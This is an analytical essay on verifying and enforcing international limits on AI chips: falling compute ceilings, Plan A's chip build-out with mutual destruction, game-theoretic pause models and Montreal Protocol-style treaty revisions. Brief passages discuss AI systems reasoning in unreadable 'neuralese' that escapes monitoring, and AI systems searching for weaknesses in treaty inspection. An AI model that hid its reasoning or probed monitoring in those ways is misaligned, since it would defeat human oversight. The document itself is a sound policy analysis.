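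If the endpoint kept falling, the national ceiling would eventually be no larger than a cluster that a university lab might own. MIRI's limit for an unmonitored cluster is 16 H100s. With threefold gains and a one-year target, the ceiling for an entire country would fall to that level after about seven years, and each country could then have one such cluster and no other AI chips. The table gives the time until the ceiling reaches 16 H100s and then a single H100.

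| Yearly gain | One-year target: 16 H100s | One-year target: one H100 | Three-year target: 16 H100s | Three-year target: one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 19 years | 25 years | 16 years | 23 years |
| 3-fold | 7 years | 10 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| 7.5-fold | 4 years | 5 years | 2 years | 3 years |

One H100 has only as much computing power as a few home computers. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing power gets about 1.3 times cheaper every year, so the cost of the equivalent of 16 H100s would fall from $500,000 to around $80,000 in seven years. At that price, a government would have to monitor small businesses and some well-equipped hobbyists.

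The ceiling would become unenforceable before that. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the one-year ceiling falls to 100 H100s after five and a half years, and MIRI expects clusters smaller than that to be quite difficult to find. Phones and home computers would also start to matter. The AI Futures Project estimates that one frontier model would need 5 to 10 percent of the world's devices, and three years of threefold gains would reduce that share to 0.2 to 0.4 percent.

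These dates depend on the gains continuing for runs of every size. Sixteen H100s can do only about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so the endpoint would have to fall 2,500-fold for them to reach it. Nobody knows whether any algorithm could produce the prohibited system with so little compute. In the small runs that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the total gain over a decade was less than 100-fold. If the endpoint stopped falling after a 100-fold gain, the one-year ceiling would settle at about 400 chips.

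A research ban would change these dates more than any uncertainty about the chips. If a ban kept research at a tenth of today's level, a 2,500-fold efficiency gain would take more than two centuries, even at the top of Tadepalli's range for how much efficiency improves with research. That estimate fails if AI systems take over the research and keep speeding it up. This happened in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations of AI research with a fixed amount of compute and no growth in human staff.

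## Letting compute grow during a pause

A chip ceiling has to keep falling as algorithms improve. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would instead slow algorithmic progress and let the number of chips grow, so that most progress in AI came from more computing power in data centres that both sides can inspect.

### More chips, slower algorithms

In the scenario, the United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design AI chips and few factories make them. They then move existing chips into licensed data centres, and each country can send auditors to the other's sites, as Astral Codex Ten describes. Companies keep training models there and selling access to them. The two governments raise a shared limit on capability until the mid-2030s, when they stop at the level of top human experts. They then spend about five years using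 models at that level to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

Companies may look for better algorithms but must publish what they find, and the member states decide which discoveries are too dangerous to use. Meanwhile, the world's stock of chips keeps growing. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson's July 2026 critique for the research group Forethought, quotes planned compute growth of about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and 1.3-fold to twofold a year from 2034 to 2040. Compute would grow roughly a hundredfold by the start of 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the growth started from 200 million H100-equivalents, the scenario's figure for the start of 2029, the world would have 20 billion in 2033, more than two for every person.

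The main reason to prefer growth in chips over progress in algorithms is that algorithms leak to covert projects. Each algorithmic advance that reaches a covert project makes up for some of its shortage of chips.

Extra chips may also make AI safer. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, which people and other AI systems can check for signs of bad intentions. A smaller model might reach the same capability by reasoning in long lists of numbers that nobody can read, which researchers call "neuralese". Developers with plenty of computing power can keep using readable reasoning even if it is less efficient. Davidson accepts this argument and considers it important.

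The plan relies on slowing algorithmic progress, but it isn't clear that it would do so. The AI Futures Project argues that companies will invest less in research if their competitors can use the results at once. But many researchers like to publish, and the freedom to do so might attract more of them. According to a comment on the group's launch post, Romeo Dean, who worked on the plan, found this objection compelling and said that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Another commenter doubted that regulators could slow progress by more than a factor of two, because companies in several countries would copy a useful technique before their governments agreed whether to ban it.

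If that commenter is right, algorithms would improve only 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, which is half the pace on a logarithmic scale. With chips growing fivefold a year, the most a violator could do in a given time would rise almost ninefold a year. Today's growth in chips (2.6-fold) and algorithms (threefold) gives nearly eightfold. The slowdown would therefore shorten breakout time about as fast in its first years as the present race does.

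### The same lead, but less time

Gan's model of a mutual pause shows how growing compute can undermine an agreement that everybody obeys. The follower is six months behind the leader and has two ways of catching up:

speed of the follower = its own research + 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month.

The follower's chips affect the first term, its own research, but not the second, the knowledge that spreads from the leader. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research could go twice as fast after a year and four times as fast after two. While both countries comply, neither advances, so the gap between their models stays the same. But a follower that starts cheating in the second year has more chips to use than one that starts on the first day.

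Catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. This is less than the three-quarters drop that the fourfold speed-up might suggest, because most of the early progress still comes from the leader's ideas.

A response plan that is adequate when a pause begins can become useless later, even if nobody changes it. Suppose inspectors need ten months to detect a violation. If the follower broke the agreement on the first day, the leader would find out in time to restart. If the violation began a year later, inspectors would report it more than a month after the follower had overtaken the leader.

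When the countries have less time to catch cheating, they need more monitoring to deter it. The next table shows how the extra monitoring reduces the value of the agreement. A race is worth 1.0 to each country in Gan's units, so neither will pay for monitoring that leaves it with less.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
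|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, catch-up time reaches the critical window of 6.89 months. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

Changes to the assumptions can move this date a long way.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is worth its monitoring |
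|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader's chance to cheat also improves with compute | 12.4 |

If monitoring cost half as much, a follower that started cheating after month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause could not catch up before the pause ended.

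Shared safety research helps without slowing a violator. In Gan's simulation, a follower that matches the leader's safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the 10 percent risk in the game, lowering it to 6.8 percent. This makes keeping the agreement more valuable relative to cheating, so each country will pay more for monitoring, and the critical window shrinks from 6.89 months to 5.44. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the price of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

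The agreement ends sooner if the two countries are more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so at the assumed cost of monitoring, the pause is never worth joining. If neither country is behind, a cheater is ahead from its first day, and how long the agreement lasts depends on how large a lead the cheater needs for it to be decisive. If it needs a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If six months is enough, the agreement can't start.

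This is a difficulty for Plan A, which would make the countries more alike. China would have the same published algorithms as the United States and, by Davidson's figures, would have 20 percent of the world's compute by 2040, compared with 35 percent for the United States.

On the other hand, Plan A's stock of chips would be growing more slowly by the time of its five-year pause. In a rough recalculation with Gan's equations, still starting from a catch-up time of 12 months, an agreement would last about three years if compute doubled every year, four if every 18 months and eight if every three years. Those doubling times cover the plan's range after 2034. The pause could therefore last its full five years only if the doubling time were near the slow end of that range and the countries still had 12 months to respond after the huge growth of the early 2030s.

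Gan calls the dates conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The model's payoffs are invented, and it leaves out false alarms and renegotiation. It also assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate, even though a pause might well change how much companies invest. With the scenario's own, much higher risks, the pause is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

The benefit of a long pause is also uncertain. In the simulation, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent if the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. If both programmes run to completion, the probability with the same pause is 79 percent. The general result, that growing compute shortens the time to respond unless something else improves, is more robust than any of these numbers. It holds even if the gap between the two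 countries' models never changes.

### How fast a breakdown would run

Davidson objects that if the agreement fails, the compute built during the pause would make an intelligence explosion faster. He compares the new data centres to dry tinder that a city piles up while a fire waits outside its gates. According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase by 2033 would therefore make it 25 times faster, shortening a year-long explosion to two weeks. A ten-thousandfold increase by 2040 would make it about 600 times faster, shortening the same explosion to less than a day.

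The estimate depends on how strongly compute affects research. The table compares it with two other rules, for a breakout that would have taken a year with the chips of 2030.

| Effect of ten times as many chips | Breakout in 2033 | Breakout in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times faster, as in the formula for the chip ceiling | 4 days | 53 minutes |
| Five times faster, as Davidson reports | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
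| About three times faster, as in Gan's model | 5 weeks | 4 days |

The figures for 2040 are probably too short. If an experiment takes a week, ten thousand times as many chips will let researchers run more experiments in that week, but they will still have to wait a week for the results. This should not reassure governments much, because even five weeks is shorter than the three months assumed earlier for noticing and stopping an open violation.

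The relationship between compute and research speed that would make progress so fast after the deal broke down also makes covert projects slow. If ten times as many chips make research five times faster, a project with a two-hundredth of the chips works about 40 times more slowly. Plan A and its critic can therefore agree on the effect of compute, and both regard the collapse of the deal as a serious danger. They disagree about whether governments would then destroy the declared chips in time, as the plan requires.

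Algorithms that the member states had banned would accumulate along with chips. Companies would have published them, and a violator could start using all of them at once. More countries and companies would also have enough computing power for a dangerous project. Davidson expects this to make the pause unstable, because a government that fears a rival could reach superintelligence within a week has a reason to get there first.

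How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and would almost certainly kill everyone has little reason to worry that the plan would make it come faster. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, Davidson thinks the build-out could cause the explosion it was supposed to make safe.

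### Destroying the chips instead of limiting them

Plan A gives each country the power to destroy the other's chips as a substitute for a long warning. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China.

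Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a related idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that it should have cited this work and promised to add a citation. Plan A goes further by putting the targets of sabotage where the other side can reach them.

Davidson doubts that inspectors would notice a violation quickly enough. Even a few days' delay could let the violator finish, or copy its new models and algorithms out of the data centres before the centres were destroyed. A violator could also set millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. He suggests that every permitted AI system should refuse to help with this, though inspectors need to study the same weaknesses to fix them.

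The other country might also be unable to act in time. The violator might have secretly disabled the mechanism that stops the chips, or flown in troops to defend the buildings. Banning a country from keeping forces anywhere near its own data centres would help. A third AI power would complicate matters. If Europe put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and some within reach of China, neither could destroy all of them alone, so each would depend on its rival to help stop a European breakout.

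Davidson worries most that a government might have the power to destroy the chips and decide not to use it. In a nuclear standoff, each side holds back because it expects retaliation, but Plan A requires a government to strike even though it expects to lose its own data centres in return. The government would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy, because the violator could otherwise rebuild quickly. A president who inherited the agreement might hesitate for several days, which could be too long.

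The threat would also be more believable from the United States than from China. Each country would keep a reserve of chips in storage, safe from destruction and equal to what it had before the deal. The United States would own 80 percent of the world's reserve and China 8 percent. If both carried out the threat in 2040, the United States would go from having less than twice China's compute to having ten times as much. China would therefore have to accept a much worse position to punish an American violation, while the United States would gain relative to China by punishing a Chinese one.

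The threat in Gan's game can also lack credibility, but for the opposite reason. In that game, the response to cheating is to resume racing, which a leader won't do if it thinks the race would probably end in catastrophe. Under Plan A, the response is to destroy everybody's chips, which a government will do only if it thinks letting the violator continue would be catastrophic. A government that became less afraid of AI over the years would be more willing to race and less willing to destroy its own data centres.

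Davidson proposes letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. If a system had a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be 11 percent.

The AI Futures Project largely answers that its plan already takes the problem seriously, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* counts Davidson's criticism among the constructive ones. The group's members say they prefer progress through chips only as part of a reversible deal with mutually assured chip destruction. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, also points to mutual destruction as the plan's answer to the dry-tinder problem. But this doesn't answer a critic who doubts that governments would carry out the destruction.

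Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, finds that the plan describes monitoring and mutual destruction in detail but hardly explains how the two countries would make decisions. It also warns that a government might use the power to destroy chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain an advantage by destroying both countries' chips.

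### Limiting hardware or limiting software

A chip ceiling gives a minimum breakout time if its designers have correctly estimated the endpoint and the number of hidden chips. Plan A does not guarantee a minimum, but it gives each side a good view of what the other's data centres are doing and provides a way to return to the chip stocks that existed before the deal.

Those stocks were large. With 80 percent of 200 million H100-equivalents in reserve, the United States could repeat the largest known training run (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) in about two hours, and China could do it in 22 hours. In the scenario, superintelligence was about a year away when the pause began. Successful mutual destruction would therefore put it about a year away again, minus any time the violator saved by using what everyone had learned since the pause began.

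People would give up far more at the start under the ceiling, since 40,000 chips could serve only about 46 million people. Under Plan A, services keep growing and AI pays for a citizens' dividend, which in Astral Codex Ten's summary rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Mowshowitz considers the economic forecasts too optimistic but thinks the plan could survive much slower growth. The largest loss under Plan A would come if the deal collapsed and the countries carried out their threat, because people who had come to live on the dividend would lose most of it. That is one more reason to doubt that their government would carry out the threat.

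Davidson leans towards a design between these two. Governments would stop building chips and chip factories, keep the chips they have, and let capability rise slowly through better software. This would preserve today's AI services. Davidson admits that better software is more likely to leak to covert projects than better hardware. To reduce that risk, he suggests stronger security, methods that work only with huge amounts of compute, and software that runs well only on the chips in permitted data centres.

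But better software shortens a breakout too. Plan A's chips would multiply about 2.5-fold a year, or ten-thousandfold in ten years. Tadepalli's pooled estimate for the normal pace of algorithmic progress is also 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, ten years of software progress on a frozen stock of chips would shorten a given training run by the same factor as Plan A's build-out. Davidson's alternative is therefore safer in this respect only if governments hold software progress well below its usual pace. If software improved 1.3-fold a year, for instance, the training run would become about 14 times shorter in a decade.

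Davidson also argues that governments should begin with the design that is easier to abandon. If they freeze hardware first and later find that they can't make the new software safe, they can still build more chips, though this will take time. If they build chips first and then find that they can't destroy them quickly, they have to persuade everybody to give up expensive data centres. This is a convincing argument against building first, but a weaker one for improving software, because nobody can undo the discovery of an algorithm. Governments that want to be able to change course should limit both chips and software progress at first.

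The countries can't pause for ever. Astral Codex Ten considers the collapse of the agreement the biggest risk of going too slowly, since the countries might end up where they began without having learned how to make AI safe. The AI Futures Project also worries that a small covert project could keep improving its algorithms during a long pause and come close to superintelligence.

Some readers of the plan would go further and dismantle the chip industry, including its factories and their equipment. One of them guessed in the discussion of the launch post that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. The AI Futures Project replied that dismantling it could be as good as Plan A or better. If the guess is right, countries would have years to negotiate a new agreement even if the first collapsed overnight, provided that they had also destroyed most of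 the chips they already owned. Otherwise, with the stocks of late 2026, they could do a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP within days without any new factories.

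## Changing the ceiling after an agreement is signed

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in TIME that governments should cap the computing power anyone, including governments and militaries, may use to train an AI system, and keep lowering the cap as training algorithms improve. This cap would apply to training runs instead of national chip stocks, but better algorithms make both kinds of limit go out of date. The essay does not specify who would decide on each cut, or on what evidence.

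States could write the cuts into the agreement's text, calculate them from measurements of algorithmic efficiency, or leave them to a joint body. In all three cases, the ceiling has to guarantee the target warning period until the next cut, so the longer states wait between cuts, the lower the ceiling has to start. Suppose a ceiling of 40,000 chips gives one year of warning today, and efficiency triples every year. States that revise the ceiling once a year would have to start at about 13,000 chips.

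| Time between cuts | Highest starting ceiling that keeps a year of warning throughout |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 36,500 |
| 6 months | 23,100 |
| 1 year | 13,300 |
| 3 years | 1,500 |

### Cuts written into the agreement

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) phases out these substances on a fixed schedule. In its current form, it required countries to hold their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, cut it to a quarter of that level from 1994, and stop almost entirely from 1996. Developing countries got more time. The Iran deal also had a schedule, but its limits loosened over time.

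A schedule might divide the chip ceiling by three every year. Nobody would have to supply data after signing, and each cut would take effect without a vote. But the negotiators would have to predict algorithmic progress years ahead. If the ceiling fell threefold in the first year while efficiency rose 7.5-fold, a year of warning would shrink to less than five months. If efficiency rose only 1.5-fold, the warning would grow to two years, and each state would have given up 13,300 more chips than a year of warning required.

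Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for training 7.2-fold, a reduction that would ordinarily take about two years. Another invention of that size would cut a year of warning to seven weeks, and a fixed schedule would not account for it.

States would do most of their gaming of the limits before they signed. If the schedule set each country's limit as a percentage of its existing stock, a country could buy chips during the negotiations to raise its allowance. The Montreal Protocol avoided this by using 1986, the year before signature, as its baseline. It still made an exception for some factories that were already under construction or under contract, and countries with half-built data centres would surely ask for the same exception. Once the schedule was in force, a violator would also know that the best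 time to start is just before a cut.

### Cuts that follow a measurement

Inspectors could instead estimate each month how much algorithmic efficiency had risen, and divide the ceiling by that factor.

MIRI's draft agreement would provide some of the data needed to update the ceiling, because its technical body may test models from the medium-sized training runs that need approval. Scher and colleagues want these tests to show how capable a model a given amount of training now produces, so that the body can revise its limits. If the agreement set the ceiling by a formula, a new ceiling could be calculated from the test results without any negotiation.

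The obvious way to cheat is to make progress look slow, by training the models badly or holding back the best methods. Even small deceptions compound. If efficiency triples every year but the tests show only a 2.5-fold gain, after three years the ceiling is 2,600 chips instead of 1,500, and the year of warning has shrunk to seven months. The tests would also miss undeclared methods, particularly since the draft allows only approved techniques in these runs.

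Governments would also argue about what to measure. The draft uses the threefold yearly gain, but in December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that "catch-up" progress might be as fast as 60-fold a year. After one year, the ceiling would be 13,300 chips at the first rate and about 670 at the second. Catch-up progress measures how fast the compute needed to match existing AI capabilities falls. It may overstate how fast the endpoint compute falls, because nobody has reached the endpoint yet. Governments would still have to choose one measure for the formula in advance, and each would work out how the options would affect it before agreeing.

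### A body that can act at once

In MIRI's draft, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, decides by consensus. It oversees a technical body led by a Director-General, whom it appoints for four years and can recall. The technical body can change most definitions and limits, but either government can veto a change. In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training runs, the size of exempt clusters and the boundaries of forbidden research. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. An agreement with a national chip ceiling would have to add the ceiling to the list of what the Director-General can change in an emergency.

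The technical body would have better information than any formula could use, including inspection records, test results and whatever intelligence the two governments chose to share. It could also respond to a breakthrough within a day. However, the consensus rule, which Scher and colleagues value because it makes the limits hard to relax, makes them just as hard to tighten. If the Director-General halved the ceiling after a breakthrough and one government objected, the old ceiling would return on day 31, even though better algorithms had made it too high. A government could also demand an unrelated concession in return for its approval.

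The agreement could instead keep an emergency cut in force until both governments voted to lift it. That would give the Director-General a lot of power, since one government's support would be enough to make a mistaken cut permanent.

Another version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, removes the veto. It was published online with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its 15-country council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. If they can't reach consensus on an emergency change within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. With the minimum attendance of ten, six countries could lower the American or Chinese ceiling. This would be faster, but neither country seems likely to accept it. Experts also have doubts about leaving such decisions to governments alone. *Survey on thresholds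 for advanced AI systems* (2025), which questioned 166 experts, found general agreement that several kinds of stakeholder should set thresholds.

Both drafts also provide for a review conference every three years, but Scher and colleagues say this interval may need to be shorter. With threefold gains each year, the correct ceiling would fall by a factor of 27 between conferences.

The September 2026 pause proposal would have an authority respond to leaks. In its example, the strongest permitted model is 20 percent more powerful than the next one, and somebody leaks a method that improves algorithmic efficiency by 20 percent. The authority would then consider ordering the destruction of the stronger model's weights, which would make the weaker model the new limit. If somebody published the weights of a model above the permitted level, the authority would reduce the number of chips anyone could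 hold. For example, if those weights reduced the computation a violator needed from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the one-year ceiling would fall from 40,000 chips to 32,000.

Cutting chips is the more reliable response to either kind of leak, because inspectors can't confirm that a company has deleted every copy of a model. But a state with many hidden chips could abuse this rule by leaking a method on purpose, since the cut would apply only to declared chips, which might be all its rivals have.

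### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its limits

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its schedule through a procedure called adjustment. After a scientific assessment, they may change how much of a listed chemical countries can produce or consume, and by when. The secretariat has to circulate proposals at least six months before the meeting that considers them. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party without ratification, even those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice. Adding a new chemical to the protocol requires an amendment, which countries do have to ratify.

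The parties adjusted the Montreal Protocol at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), most of the changes adopted in Vienna on 7 December 1995 took effect eight months later, on 5 August 1996. Those adopted in Copenhagen in November 1992 took ten months, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Counting the six months' notice before the meeting, even the Vienna changes took at least 14 months. In that time, threefold yearly gains would cut a year of warning to just over three months. The parties can choose an earlier starting date, but an AI agreement would also need a much shorter notice period.

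An AI agreement could still copy the main idea, which is that legislatures approve the procedure once and later cuts need no further ratification.

Some other features of the Montreal Protocol would not carry over. The protocol limits what countries make and buy each year, and its definition of a controlled substance excludes CFCs inside finished products such as refrigerators. A falling chip ceiling would require countries at the limit to give up chips they already have. The protocol's two-thirds vote works because it has many parties. In a council of two, any majority decision would require both members to agree.

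The protocol also lets countries transfer production allowances to one another, as long as their combined production stays within the limits. This makes sense for ozone because the chemicals do the same damage wherever they are produced. Breakout time, however, depends on how many chips one state has. If a state bought another's entire allowance, it would have twice as many chips and half the breakout time.

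The best arrangement is probably a schedule of steep cuts in the ratified text, which the technical body could make steeper if its tests showed faster progress. Slowing the cuts would require both governments to agree. The ceiling would then keep falling if one government used its veto or negotiations stalled, and a government that wanted to keep more chips would have to produce evidence that progress was slow. If the cuts proved deeper than necessary, states would want some of their chips back, and whether they could get them would depend on where the chips had gone.

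### Where a surplus chip goes

If the ceiling falls from 40,000 chips to 13,300, a state at the old ceiling has 26,700 too many. Under MIRI's draft, each surplus chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction. The owner must give 14 days' notice before moving it and needs permission to salvage its parts. A state also can't destroy chips unsupervised, since it could then easily hide some and claim to have destroyed them.

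The next table shows how long a breakout would take if the agreement collapsed the following day. It leaves out new production.

| Where the 26,700 surplus chips are | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| Destroyed | 12 months |
| In sealed storage at home, usable at once | 4 months |
| In sealed storage at home, with two months to reinstall them | 5 months |
| At a jointly controlled site abroad, out of the state's reach | 12 months |
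| At a site with another state's 26,700 chips, all of which the violator seizes | 10 weeks |

Destroying chips gives the most dependable result, but only if factories can't quickly replace them. At the rate Huawei was shipping chips in late 2025, a state could replace all 26,700 in under three weeks. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world decommissioned its AI chips and their supply chain. They don't recommend doing this. They think inspectors can track chips and check how owners use them, so they doubt that the longer breakout time is worth losing every AI service.

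Storing the chips at home keeps them available in case the cut was a mistake. With seals and cameras, inspectors could know as soon as somebody opened the warehouse, saving the months they might otherwise spend looking for a violation. But they would then have four months to respond instead of twelve. Foreign guards wouldn't add much time, since the state's army could overrun them.

Chips at a site in a third country could keep serving customers over the internet, as long as inspectors were sure the chips were doing nothing else. The host would need to be able to keep both owners out. The last row of the table shows a good reason to keep the two owners' chips in separate places.

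A technical lock could do the same job as distance. Scher and colleagues mention chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep running, and switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. A state would then gain nothing by opening the warehouse unless its engineers could break the lock, in which case the warning time would be back to four months.

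A state that left the agreement openly would be legally required, during its 12 months' notice, to move its large clusters and chipmaking machines to a location under Council-approved control or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers are hard to enforce. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

### Whether states would keep giving up chips

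Later cuts to the ceiling would cost a state far less than the first. This weakens the main objection to a falling ceiling, which is that governments won't keep giving up expensive equipment year after year. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, going from 40,000 chips to 13,300 would cost about $830 million, which a large government could afford. For the United States, the first cut, from about 30 million H100-equivalents to 40,000, would mean giving up over $900 billion worth of chips at the same price.

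With later cuts, the lost services would probably matter more than the lost hardware. At OpenAI's 2025 level of service, 26,700 chips serve about 31 million people. Better algorithms might offset some of this loss by letting each remaining chip serve more people.

Scher and colleagues point to two treaties in which states agreed to give up costly weapons. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty listed by name the ships that each navy had to scrap, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each. But those governments knew when they signed what they would lose, whereas governments that agreed to a falling ceiling on chips would be promising cuts whose size depended on future inventions.

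One reply is that chips don't last long anyway. Scher and colleagues put their useful life at a few years. The next table shows a hypothetical state that starts with 40,000 chips, evenly spread in age, and buys no replacements. Each chip lasts five years. The ceilings are the earlier estimates for different levels of AI research.

| Research during the agreement | One-year ceiling after 3 years | Chips still working | Working chips to surrender |
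|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.4-fold a year | 2,500 | 16,000 | 13,500 |
| Stays at today's level | 10,000 | 16,000 | 6,000 |
| Falls to a tenth | 31,000 | 16,000 | None |

In the last row, the state could even buy 15,000 replacements. An effective research ban would therefore remove most of the objection to later cuts, while a weak one would leave states with thousands of working chips to hand over. The five-year life is also uncertain. Owners often retire chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, so if an agreement made new chips scarce, they would have good reason to keep the old ones going. Fixed retirement dates would address this, but owners would have to surrender chips that still worked.

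An agreement can also limit chip production, and countries have already accepted similar limits under the Montreal Protocol. MIRI's draft lets the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year, leaving enough to replace old ones and expand modestly for approved uses. Less production capacity also allows a higher ceiling. By the earlier formula, a state that gave up the capacity to make 20,000 chips a year could keep 10,000 more of its existing chips. It would have to dismantle the production lines, however, because it could restart idle ones after a breach.

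Neither reply helps much with the first cut. If the United States stopped buying chips and waited for its 30 million to wear out, it would still have 12 million after three years. With threefold yearly gains, it could by then do the prohibited run in about an hour if it could use all 12 million at once.
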